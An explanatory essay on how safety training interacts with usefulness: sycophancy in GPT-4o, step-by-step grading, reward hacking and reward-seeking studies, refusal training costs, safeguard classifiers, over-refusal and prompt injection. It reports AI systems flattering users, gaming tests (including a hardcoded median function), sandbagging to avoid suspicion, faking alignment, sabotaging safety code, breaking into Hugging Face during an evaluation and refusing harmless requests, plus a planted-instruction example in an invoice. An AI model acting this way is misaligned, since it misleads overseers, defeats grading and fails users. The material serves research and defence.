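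Christiano argues that others would have built RLHF anyway. One commenter objected that if this is true, the safety researchers achieved nothing, and if it is false, they did harm. The reply in the thread was that doing something sooner has value even if it would have happened later, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefit. That is fair, but Christiano's case then depends on a head start helping safety research more than product development. This is plausible for 2017–2020, when few people were studying the safety of language models, but nobody has measured it. The later spread of preference training across the industry shows only that companies wanted the method, not when they would have found it.

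### When approval is the wrong target

RLHF teaches a model to produce answers that people approve of, and people sometimes approve of the wrong thing. In one mild example, InstructGPT was asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, and it replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspected this was partly because they had asked raters to reward humility, which led the reward model to favour hedging.

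When the raters are ordinary users, the greater danger is sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version did this on a large scale. The company gave an unusually detailed account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and newer data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI already trained its models on a mix of rewards for qualities such as correctness and safety. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

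OpenAI's tests before release mostly looked good. The company also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users, and the group seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI relied on the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions and released the model.

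The release began on Thursday, 24 April, and reached all users the next day. ChatGPT started to praise almost any idea a user proposed, and VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reported that it even supported delusions and destructive plans. OpenAI said that the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, and that this raised concerns about mental health and emotional dependence. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

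By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it quickly reduced the problem by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday, 28 April, it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first public explanation, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in Willison, 2025). It later promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to treat problems of personality, deception and reliability as reasons to delay a launch, even when A/B tests look good.

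OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' immediate approval and then relied on that same approval to check the result, so the check could not reveal the fault. This happened even though the company's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a grown-up mode* (2025), published before GPT-4.5 came out, reported that an earlier revision said a model should be a "firm sounding board" and not "a sponge that doles out praise".

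The episode shows that how closely safety and usefulness go together depends on what the developer measures. The update did well when judged on single answers but badly over several days of use. This does not mean that preference training always makes models sycophantic, since the previous version of GPT-4o had been through it too and OpenAI considered its answers more balanced. Once users complained, OpenAI's commercial interest matched its users' welfare. The company would have less reason to act on milder flattery, which people enjoy and do not complain about.

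Later measurements suggest that sycophancy persists. In 2026 Anthropic studied conversations in which people asked its model Claude for personal guidance. According to figures Willison quoted that May, it found sycophantic behaviour in 38% of conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships, and described these two subjects as exceptions. On both subjects, users may badly want agreement, and there is often no correct answer to check against.

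OpenAI has reported progress on a related problem, how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. It worked with more than 170 mental health experts on an October 2025 update, and its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a 65–80% reduction in responses that fell short of OpenAI's standard. The figure covers distress and related matters such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, and a model could improve on these while still flattering someone about a business plan. The two companies measured different behaviour in different conversations, so we cannot tell from their figures whether sycophancy has become more or less common since GPT-4o.

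### Serving what people value

OpenAI's October 2026 revision of its Model Spec addresses the gap between what users approve of and what is good for them. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026) organises the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The foundation is faithfulness to human intent, which OpenAI describes as "understanding and helping people pursue what matters to them" (quoted in Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026).

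In the new text, OpenAI warns that a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" will fail people in situations they did not anticipate (reproduced in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). It also warns against the opposite error, where a model privately decides what someone really wants and acts on it. The model should consider how a user might feel after learning more or thinking longer, and raise this where appropriate, but leave the decision to the user. For example, if someone is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that they may regret it.

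The Spec applies the same idea to opinions. A user can ask the model to argue for one side, but the model should not assume that the user wants this just because they would welcome agreement. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, connected this rule with growing criticism of chatbots that flatter their users. OpenAI also dropped most of its detailed style rules and now wants the model to adapt its style to what people prefer. The model therefore has to adapt its tone to the user without changing its judgement, and the line between warmth and flattery may be hard to draw.

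Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI, thought the new Spec was broadly similar to the old one and welcomed its longer discussion of the letter and spirit of instructions. He objected to OpenAI cutting passages that told the model to love humanity and be curious, because he did not regard these as matters of style. He also criticised many of the new examples for having obvious answers, so they help little in hard cases.

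Training is hard when a user's first reaction differs from their considered view. A company can easily collect millions of button presses, but to learn what users think of an answer a month later, it has to wait and ask them. OpenAI says its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec and it is exploring new training methods to teach them the values in it. If those methods work, the model may lose some A/B tests to a more flattering one, and the company would have to accept those losses to get the benefit.

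## Better grading of AI work and the prevention of reward hacking

Preference training is only as good as its raters' judgment. A person can easily tell whether a summary is clear, but might need days to find a subtle bug in a large program or a false step in a long proof. When raters miss such errors, training rewards work that only looks right. *Scalable oversight* is the study of ways to judge work that is too hard for a person to check without help.

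### Ways to check difficult work

The simplest way to improve grading is to grade each step of an answer instead of only the result. Steps are easier to grade because many people can tell whether line 7 of a proof follows from line 6, while few can take in all 40 lines at a glance.

An AI critic is a model that points out possible errors to a human reviewer or to another model. This helps because confirming a bug is usually much quicker than finding it. In 2024 OpenAI built CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to find bugs in ChatGPT's code. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did, but it also reported some that did not exist.

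In debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for different answers and a human judge picks the winner. Suppose they disagree about whether a 300-page lease lets a tenant leave early. Each quotes clauses and attacks the other's reading, so the judge only has to read the few clauses in dispute. The method relies on false claims being harder to defend than to refute. That is plausible when the judge can look up the disputed point, but less so when the judge can't understand it.

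Using any of these methods in training makes a model both safer and more useful. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a hard maths problem. Ten are sound, ten reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, and 80 are wrong. A grader that checks only the final answer rewards 20 attempts, half of them faulty. A grader that also catches nine of the ten faulty ones rewards 11 attempts, one of them faulty. Training with the second grader therefore reinforces sound mathematics more consistently and gives the model less practice at making faulty reasoning pass as correct.

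A developer could instead use a critic only to audit a finished model, which would leave the model's abilities unchanged. But a critic good enough for auditing is often good enough for training, and the developer has a commercial reason to use it that way.

### Grading each step

The best-known test of step-by-step grading is OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), which compared two graders of maths solutions, both built from the base version of GPT-4. One learned to predict whether a solution's final answer was right. The other learned from people who marked each step as correct, incorrect or neutral, and stopped at the first mistake. Its training data contained about 800,000 marks on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. The researchers mostly had people mark solutions that their current grader rated highly despite a wrong final answer, because these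 showed where the grader went wrong.

The step grader estimates the probability p that each step is correct, and multiplies these to score the whole solution:

score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

A single doubtful step is enough to give a solution a low score. If the grader gives each of ten steps a 98% chance of being correct, the solution scores 0.82, but if it gives one of them only 30%, the score falls to 0.25.

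In a test of the graders, a model wrote many solutions to each problem, and each grader picked the solution it scored highest. The step grader's picks had the right answer on 78.2% of 500 competition problems. On more than 200 questions from recent science and maths exams, which the model could not have seen in training, the step grader's picks were right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the final-answer grader.

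The two graders had learned from different sets of solutions, so Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison with smaller models trained on identical solutions, marked by the large step grader. Step grading again did better, whatever the amount of data. They argue that most attempts at a hard problem contain an error somewhere, so a grader learns little from the fact that an attempt failed and much more from where it failed.

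They described the result as a "negative alignment tax". On the exam questions, the tax relative to the final-answer grader was 63.8 − 72.9 = −9.1 points. They also considered step grading safer, because it rewards reasoning that people endorse and does not treat a good outcome as proof of good behaviour. But they measured only the gain in accuracy. They did not use either grader to train the model that wrote the solutions, so the experiment could not show whether that model would learn to exploit one. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) lists the same experiment among ways to make a trained model more capable, and puts the gain at about 8%.

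### Why final answers came back

Most reasoning models were not trained this way. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, it reported training the model mainly with automatic checks of final answers. DeepSeek had also tried grading steps, but found it hard to define a step or to judge automatically whether one was right, and it expected the model to exploit a learned grader. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar trade-off. Final-answer rewards are easy to produce when a program can check the answer, but they don't show which step caused a failure. Step rewards give more feedback, but they are harder to collect and easier to exploit if the developer specifies them badly. Some systems use both.

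This weakens the safety argument from 2023. It may be easier for a model to write steps that a learned grader scores highly than to fool a program that compares two numbers. But the program doesn't check how the model reached its answer, and much valuable work, such as a research report, has no answer that a program can compare. Developers still need people or AI graders for that work. AI graders and critics have improved along with the models they judge, but those models have also become better at working out what a grader looks for.

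### Reward hacking in code

Software seems an ideal subject for automatic grading, because the grader can run the program and see whether it passes a set of tests. Suppose the task is to write a function that finds the median of a list, and the model discovers that the tests use only two lists. It could write this:

```python
def median(xs):
    if xs == [3, 1, 2]: return 2
    if xs == [4, 1, 3, 2]: return 2.5
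    return 0
```

A model that writes a function that passes its tests but is useless for anything else is reward hacking, and training that rewards passed tests will make this more common. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained two open models on coding tasks and rewarded them for passing the tests. Both learned to edit the test files.

Commercial models do similar things. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes current systems as routinely writing code for specific test cases and playing down problems in their work. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) collects other examples. When the evaluator METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model's early submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests. METR recorded a higher cheating rate for this model than for any other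 public model it had tested with the same software. In another case, a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos gained access to the correct answers without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

A customer who pays for a working function and gets the one above has bought a defective product. Preventing such hacks therefore makes AI more useful as well as better aligned, so companies have good reason to do it without outside pressure.

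They also have some ability to predict what will work. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of training its own model, gives a rule for how strongly each round of reinforcement learning reinforces a behaviour:

push = c × π × A

Training pushes the model towards a behaviour with strength cπA, where c is a constant, π is the share of the model's answers that show the behaviour, and A is its average advantage (how much better those answers score than other answers to the same prompt). A behaviour that appears in 40% of answers with an advantage of 0.1 gets a push of 0.04c, eight times the 0.005c for one that appears in 1% of answers with an advantage of 0.5. If the developer changes the reward so that A becomes negative, the behaviour becomes rarer. The report covers 318 training runs and found that changes to the reward accurately predicted the suppression of misbehaviour.

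The advantage A depends on what the grader detects, so a hack that the grader misses keeps its positive advantage no matter how much the developer would dislike it.

### When cheating on tests spreads

Learning to reward hack could lead a model to misbehave in other ways. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on coding tests, then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks that Anthropic had used to train its commercial models. The model learned to cheat, as expected. It also began to do things that the tests had never rewarded, such as cooperating with malicious users, faking agreement with its developers' aims and trying to sabotage code for safety research. Standard safety training on chat-like prompts made it behave well in chat-like tests,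 but the misbehaviour persisted when it worked as an agent.

The researchers then changed the model's training instructions to present this kind of cheating as acceptable, a technique known as *inoculation prompting*. The model still learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour mostly did not appear. A likely explanation is that the new instructions give the model permission to cheat. Without them, every rewarded hack is also an act of disobedience, so training strengthens a general habit of acting against the developer's wishes.

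A developer can therefore reduce the wider misbehaviour without reducing the hacking. Closing the loopholes in the tests is a coupled fix, because it gives customers better code and also removes the source of the wider misbehaviour. Inoculation prompting is separable, since it makes the model safer but leaves it just as likely to write the useless median function. A company guided only by complaints about code would have little reason to use it.

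The researchers supplied the knowledge of the hacks, so the experiment does not show how often the same thing would happen without it. Højmark and colleagues describe inoculation prompting as a partial remedy, and cite later work in which models trained this way still misbehaved, but only in particular contexts. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues, more hopefully, that training constrains a model's actions much more tightly than its motives, so developers may be able to instil good motives even in settings that reward bad actions.

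Research on how traits spread makes these results less mysterious. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, borrow an equation from evolutionary biology for traits that the reward does not target:

change in trait = Cov(ω, s)

For each answer, s is how much of the trait it shows, and ω is the answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when answers with more of the trait gain probability. Suppose half of a model's answers show a trait (s = 1) and half do not (s = 0). If training makes the first half 10% more likely (ω = 1.1) and the second half 10% less likely (ω = 0.9), the covariance is 0.05. The trait then rises from 50% of answers to 55%, even if the reward criteria don't include it.

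Soubki and colleagues trained a very small language model to answer four-option arithmetic questions. Each question came with a hint about the answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. When at least half of the hints in training were right, the model ended up following almost every wrong hint in the test. Copying a hint that is right half the time beats random guessing, so training reinforced deference to the hints even though nobody had decided to reward it.

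Good traits, too, may generalise beyond the behaviour being trained. OpenAI reported in 2026 that adding a small amount of training on traits such as concern for human welfare to a broader programme also improved results on separate tests of reward hacking and deception.

### Models that side with the grader

A model can also behave well for the wrong reason. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) distinguishes reward hacking from *reward-seeking*, which is reasoning about what will score well and then doing it. Years ago, an AI system playing a boat-racing game learned to go in circles collecting points, which was reward hacking without reward-seeking because the system had no concept of a reward. A model that could special-case the tests, but instead writes exactly the code the customer wanted because it expects a grader to notice special-casing, is reward-seeking without reward hacking.

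Ordinary tests cannot detect this, since a reward-seeker and a well-aligned model act alike whenever the grader rewards what the developer intends. Højmark and colleagues, a team from Apollo Research and OpenAI, got round the problem by changing what models believed about their grader:

1. They wrote thousands of fictional documents, such as memos and news articles, in which OpenAI's automatic grader prefers one style of code and another authority prefers the opposite. For example, the grader might want double quotation marks and OpenAI's leadership single ones. The other authority could also be users or, as a control, EU law.
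2. They trained one copy of a model on these documents, and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same coding tasks, where nothing in the prompt mentioned the preferences.
4. They calculated a gap, which is the rate of double quotation marks when the grader wants them minus the rate when the other authority does. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

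The documents described only what each authority wanted, never how AI models behaved, so the models could not simply imitate an example.

The team applied this to four checkpoints (saved versions) from a training run of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The run was meant to improve capability and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew during training, whichever authority the grader conflicted with. When two other authorities conflicted, such as users and EU law, the gap between them changed comparatively little.

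They then repeated the test with honesty in place of quotation marks. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish its task only by using it. A late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time after reading documents in which the grader rewarded finished tasks and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. It did so 9% of the time when the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted finished tasks. For an early checkpoint the rates were 40% and 24%, so the difference grew from 16 points to 78. Without any documents, the late checkpoint broke its promise at close to the 87% rate, so its behaviour changed because it learned that honesty would score well, even though it also read that the leadership wanted the task finished.

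The method also gave sensible results on models whose habits the team knew in advance. Redwood Research's hacking version of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, had an average gap of 86 points in the grader's favour on one style choice, against 33 for the original. For the other hacking model, based on Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 points to 15, which fits Redwood's impression that this model had a weaker tendency to hack. The method did worse with a model the team had trained to please users, which still slightly favoured the grader on three of four sets of tasks.

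The evidence of a rise during training comes from a single run and mostly from short coding tasks. In a first attempt to reproduce it elsewhere, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect. Olmo's training may not have produced the tendency. But Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents many times before the method worked reliably, and they warn that a negative result on a new model could just mean that the documents did not suit it.

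### More varied training

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and co-authors from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a mathematical framework for the pressures that make traits more or less common during training. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

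Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* gives the intuition that training reinforces a widely applicable habit in more situations. Suppose a developer has enough computing power for 10,000 training episodes. If every episode uses the same coding task, the model can practise a trick specific to that task 10,000 times. If the developer spreads the episodes evenly over 1,000 tasks, the model can practise each task's trick only ten times, but the habit of working out what the grader checks could be rewarded in all 10,000.

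In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can win even if it is very rare at the start, provided that training is varied enough. Each tenfold drop in its starting rate multiplies the variety needed by a roughly constant factor.

Adding variety to a model's training is a standard way to correct narrow bad habits, and it also tends to make the model useful for more jobs. A model trained on one type of test may learn a trick that fails elsewhere, and new types of test will expose it. But a competent reward-seeker would do well on the new tests too, so adding variety could improve the product while making the model less safe without any visible sign.

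### Whether fixing visible hacks is enough

Developers can deal with a hack in two ways, which probably teach the model different things. The first is to close the loophole before the model finds it, for instance by testing the median function on random lists, so that special-casing never earns a reward. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that preventing the hacking in this sense also prevented the wider misbehaviour.

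Developers can also leave the loophole open and penalise the hacks they catch. The model might then learn to do the task honestly, or it might learn that graders penalise this hack when they see it. Either lesson would remove the visible hacks and please customers equally. The model's behaviour would depend on which lesson it had learned only when it believed that no grader was looking or that the grader was easy to fool.

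In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR concluded from the agents' behaviour and reasoning that their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored. Meinke sees the break-in as an example of how reward-seeking spreads to new situations, arguing that training had surely never rewarded breaking into Hugging Face, so the agents must have done it in pursuit of a high score. A list of known hacks would not have included this one.

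Removing visible hacks is therefore worth doing for its own sake, but it is weak evidence that the underlying aim has gone. Checking for the aim directly takes separate work. For the coding-style tests alone, Højmark and colleagues had to train 36 altered copies of each o3 checkpoint, and this work did not make o3 better at writing code.

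## Refusal training, adversarial training and safeguard classifiers

Better grading makes a model more likely to do its task properly, but a model should refuse some tasks altogether. Developers train models to do this and add separate classifiers to catch what the training misses. Customers can notice the drawbacks, because these methods may lower a model's scores, make it decline harmless requests, or require extra computing.

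### How the methods work

In refusal training, a developer collects harmful requests, pairs each one with a suitable refusal, and trains the model to imitate the refusals. Training reduces this loss:

loss = −average of log π(refusal | request)

As in RLHF, π is the probability that the model gives a particular answer, so the loss falls as the refusal becomes more likely. For a reasoning model, each example usually also contains a chain of thought about whether the request is harmful. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* that as few as ten examples were enough to make a reasoning model refuse effectively. They suggest that the model already had the relevant knowledge and that training mainly activated it.

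Adversarial training uses inputs chosen because they make the model fail. Researchers developed it for image classifiers, which can confidently mislabel a picture after changes too small for a person to see. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, give the objective as:

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ in Δ of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

Here x is an image, y is its correct label, θ stands for the model's parameters, and L is the loss. Δ is the set of changes the adversary may make, such as altering each pixel by a small amount at most. The inner step finds the permitted change δ that raises the loss most, and the outer step adjusts θ to reduce the loss on the altered image. Training is slow because the developer must repeat the search at every update. For a language model, x is a prompt. The developer looks for wordings that get the model to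 do something it should refuse, then trains the model to refuse those prompts.

A safeguard classifier scores each prompt or answer on how likely it is to be harmful, and the system blocks anything above a threshold. A lower threshold blocks more harmful content, but also more harmless content.

### A proven trade-off in image models

Adversarial training gives a model extra examples of the most difficult kind. Tsipras and colleagues found that this could improve the model overall when training data was scarce, but that with plenty of data, adversarially trained models were less accurate on ordinary images than normally trained ones. They also proved that for some tasks no amount of data can prevent this loss of accuracy.

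The proof uses an invented task with two possible labels. Each example has one strong clue, which points to the right label 95% of the time, and many weak clues, each barely better than a guess. The average of the weak clues is right more than 99% of the time, so a normally trained classifier relies on them. But an adversary can reverse all the weak clues with changes too small to reverse the strong one.

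Consider a classifier that is right on 99 of every 100 unaltered examples. The strong clue is wrong on five of the 100. Since the classifier can make only one mistake, it must trust the weak clues over the strong one on at least four of those five. Now the adversary reverses the weak clues. On the 95 examples where the strong clue is right, the classifier sees the same kind of conflict and again trusts the weak clues at least 80% of the time, this time wrongly. It gets at most 19 of the 95 right, and on the other five every clue now points the wrong way. In general, if the strong clue is right with probability p:

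accuracy under attack ≤ p / (1 − p) × (1 − ordinary accuracy)

With p = 0.95, a classifier that is 99% accurate on ordinary inputs can be at most 19% accurate under attack, and one that is 96% accurate on ordinary inputs can be at most 76% accurate under attack. A classifier that uses only the strong clue is 95% accurate with or without an attack.

Real image models show a similar loss. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared nearly all of 186 adversarially trained models, published between 2018 and 2024, with normally trained models of the same or a similar design. The average loss of ordinary accuracy ranged from 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points, depending on the images and the type of attack. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the models lost 8.5 points on average and were still right only 47% of the time under attack. The gap to the best normally trained models has narrowed over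 the years but not closed. Bunzel adds that papers on robust models rarely report this loss, so a company considering such a model cannot tell how much accuracy it would lose.

The proof applies to tasks where the most informative clues are also easy to tamper with. It does not show that refusals must make a language model less capable, since declining a question about nerve gas does not obviously require a model to give up anything useful for algebra.

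### The safety tax on reasoning models

Refusal training can greatly damage a model's reasoning. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Safety Tax* by training s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model, five times over on 1,000 harmful questions with refusals. They compared two sets of refusals. DirectRefusal had a short, fixed thought before each refusal, while the other set, from the existing SafeChain dataset, had long chains of thought. They measured the model's average score on three maths and science tests, and how often it gave harmful answers to 1,000 new harmful questions.

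| Model | Reasoning score | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training (s1.1-32B) | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B trained on DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| s1.1-32B trained on SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but its alignment tax of 30.9 points left the model worse at reasoning than it had been before its reasoning training. SafeChain's tax was only 7.1 points, but about half the harmful answers remained. On LIMO-32B, another reasoning model, SafeChain lowered the score on science questions by eight points and did not reduce harmful answers.

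The table also shows that reasoning training had raised the rate of harmful answers from 17% to 60%, so part of the safety training's effect was to reverse that increase.

Huang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off seemed unavoidable when a developer does safety training after reasoning training. But their safety stage took only ten to fifteen minutes on eight chips and contained only harmful questions, so nothing in it rewarded the model for continuing to reason well. DeepSeek, by its own account, kept improving R1's reasoning during the stage that made it more helpful and harmless. The 30.9-point drop is therefore better read as an effect of crude refusal training than as a loss that a careful developer would have to accept.

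### Refusal training with a smaller tax

Two methods from February 2026 reduce the tax, each based on a different explanation of it. Orthogonal gradient projection, which Sun and colleagues proposed, treats the tax as interference between skills. Each training step changes the model's parameters in a direction g that makes refusals more likely, and part of that change may damage other abilities. The developer uses a few hundred ordinary examples to estimate which directions affect those abilities, then removes that part of the step:

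new step = g − (g · u)u

Here u is a direction of length 1 that affects general ability. In a model with only two parameters, if g = (3, 4) and u = (1, 0), then g · u = 3 and the new step is (0, 4). This step still moves the model towards refusing, but if it is small enough, it hardly changes the model's performance on the ordinary examples. If there are several such directions, the developer removes the part of g along each one.

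Sun and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba. Two rounds of ordinary safety training lowered its score on IFEval, a test of instruction following, from 64.3 to 51.9. With projection, the score was 64.0. Resistance to harmful requests on StrongReject was also slightly better, at 97.1 against 95.5.

The paper's headline averages are less convincing. Across ten tests of safety and general ability, projection raised the average gain from 34.0% to 42.7% for the Qwen model and from 19.7% to 33.0% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For Llama, the whole improvement comes from SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, where the model got 0.3% of questions right after ordinary safety training and 3.3% with projection. Without that test, ordinary training has the slightly better average. Projection also lengthened one training run from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes,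 although mixing 10,000 general examples into the training took over four hours.

Xie and colleagues attribute the tax to training on unfamiliar text. Developers usually take example refusals from another model, so a model trained on them also learns to reason in a style that is not its own. Their method, distribution-grounded refinement, has the model rewrite each refusal and its chain of thought in its own words before training. If a rewrite rambles or comments on the instructions instead of following them, the researchers keep the original text.

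They tried this on s1.1-7B, a smaller relative of the model in *Safety Tax*. Before safety training, it averaged 57.8 on four reasoning tests. Training on the original DirectRefusal data lowered that to 18.5, while training on the rewritten refusals lowered it only to 48.7, a drop of 9.1 points instead of 39.3. The average safety score was slightly lower with the rewritten refusals, at 96.3 instead of 99.5. Rewriting helped less with two other sets of refusals, which still lowered the reasoning average by about 14 and 16 points.

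In 2025, *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* defined the safety tax as an inevitable loss and observed that a slight loss remained even with the remedies then available. More recent results cast doubt on whether the loss is inevitable. In November 2026 a different team, Sun, Liu and colleagues, used reinforcement learning in *SAVeR²* to train models on a mixture of harmful requests, maths, coding and other problems. They too used projection, but only when the step towards safety conflicted with the step towards better reasoning. A 14-billion-parameter model's average safety score rose from 65.8 to 94.3, while its average on five tests of maths, coding and knowledge rose from 73.4 to 73.8. A smaller model lost 0.7 points on the same five tests. The full DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, lost 1.3 points on the only general test reported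 for it.

### What a safeguard classifier costs

A classifier does not change the model, so it cannot damage the model's reasoning. However, it blocks some harmless requests and uses computing power to check every conversation. Anthropic has published measurements of both effects for two generations of its Constitutional Classifiers, which protect its Claude models against misuse for weapons.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first generation. The method starts with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what is allowed (such as explaining high-school chemistry) and what is not (such as acquiring restricted chemicals). A language model writes many examples of each kind, and the classifiers learn from them. One classifier checks the user's prompt, and another reads Claude's answer as Claude writes it and can stop it partway through.

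The prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, which would have made the product nearly unusable. Sharma and colleagues then expanded the list of harmless topics, reset the thresholds and switched to a smaller model for the classifiers. An improved version that covered only chemical weapons raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals in the test's 5,000 real conversations. It also increased the computing needed to run Claude by 23.7%. When the improved system covered the same range of weapons as the prototype, it refused about 1.7% of traffic.

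In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) greatly reduced the computation the system needs by checking conversations in two stages. The first stage is a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers Claude has already computed while writing its answer. They estimate that on one open model a probe would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token (a word or part of a word), compared with about 8 billion for even a small separate classifier. The probe sends suspicious exchanges, about 5.5% of the total, to a larger classifier that reads the prompt and the answer together. A false alarm from the probe only triggers this second check, so false alarms can be frequent without annoying users.

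The new system uses 3.5% as much computing as the old one and, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, adds about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4. It protects at least as well as the old system did. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the old design.

The new system reduced refusals by only about a third, from 0.073% to 0.050% of queries, when Cunningham and colleagues compared the two designs directly. Anthropic's larger figure, an 87% drop, compares the original 0.38% with the 0.05% of queries that the new system flagged in a month-long trial on real traffic. The saving in computing is much better established. It came from ordinary engineering, such as reusing calculations, running the most computing-intensive check less often and updating the underlying models. The overhead of a safeguard's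 first version can therefore be a poor guide to its eventual overhead.

### Measuring over-refusal

The usual measure of over-refusal is the false refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that a model declines. This rate depends heavily on which harmless requests the testers choose. Some tests, such as XSTest and OKTest, contain requests that only sound dangerous, like how to kill a frozen program.

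On three tests of this kind, a 7-billion-parameter model declined 4.7% of harmless requests before SAVeR² training and 47.7% afterwards. When Sun and colleagues added harmless examples to the training, the rate fell to 22.3%, and the model's safety score fell from 99.0 to 96.1. SAVeR² barely lowered the model's exam scores, but exams don't reveal these refusals because few maths problems sound dangerous.

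These percentages cannot be compared with the 0.05% for Anthropic's classifiers, which comes from real traffic. Most real requests are far from the boundary, so even an imprecise filter can have a low overall refusal rate. A few people may still get most of the refusals. If biologists sent one in every 1,000 requests and the filter blocked half of them, the overall rate would be only 0.05%, but many biologists would look for another product. Sharma and colleagues found that their improved classifiers affected chemistry questions more noticeably than general traffic.

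Anthropic later faced a similar problem in biology. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported that in August the company cut Claude Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives. It still blocked work with both peaceful and dangerous uses, such as virology and toxicology.

Before building a safeguard, a company can also decide how much over-refusal it will accept. Sharma and colleagues set limits in advance, such as at most half a percentage point more refusals on one set of real conversations, and then chose the thresholds that caught the most harmful content within those limits. Another company might set different limits, and customers would have trouble finding out. Ulurmak and Kurban found no single set of safety and refusal tests that developers apply consistently to leading models.

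### Who pays for robustness

Whether customers will pay for a protection depends largely on who is harmed without it. An agent that reads web pages, emails and files may come across instructions that a stranger has planted there. For example, an agent sorting a company's invoices might find a line in one telling it to send the customer list to an outside address. If the agent obeys, it harms the company that bought it. Buyers therefore have a direct reason to want agents that resist planted instructions, and that reason grows stronger as they give agents access to more of their data.

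This kind of robustness mostly makes an agent more useful, because an agent that follows a stranger's instructions is no longer doing its user's task. But it can also lead to a form of over-refusal. A coding agent often has to follow the set-up instructions in a project's files, so ignoring every instruction it found there would keep it safe but make it much less useful.

Some companies will also pay for certain refusals. A bank that puts a chatbot on its website does not want it to insult people or explain how to commit fraud, since the bank's name is on the page.

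However, hardly anyone chooses an assistant because it will refuse to help them make a weapon. The customers who notice this protection are mostly those it blocks. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". This protected the general public rather than Anthropic's customers in particular, and most of the people protected will never know about it.

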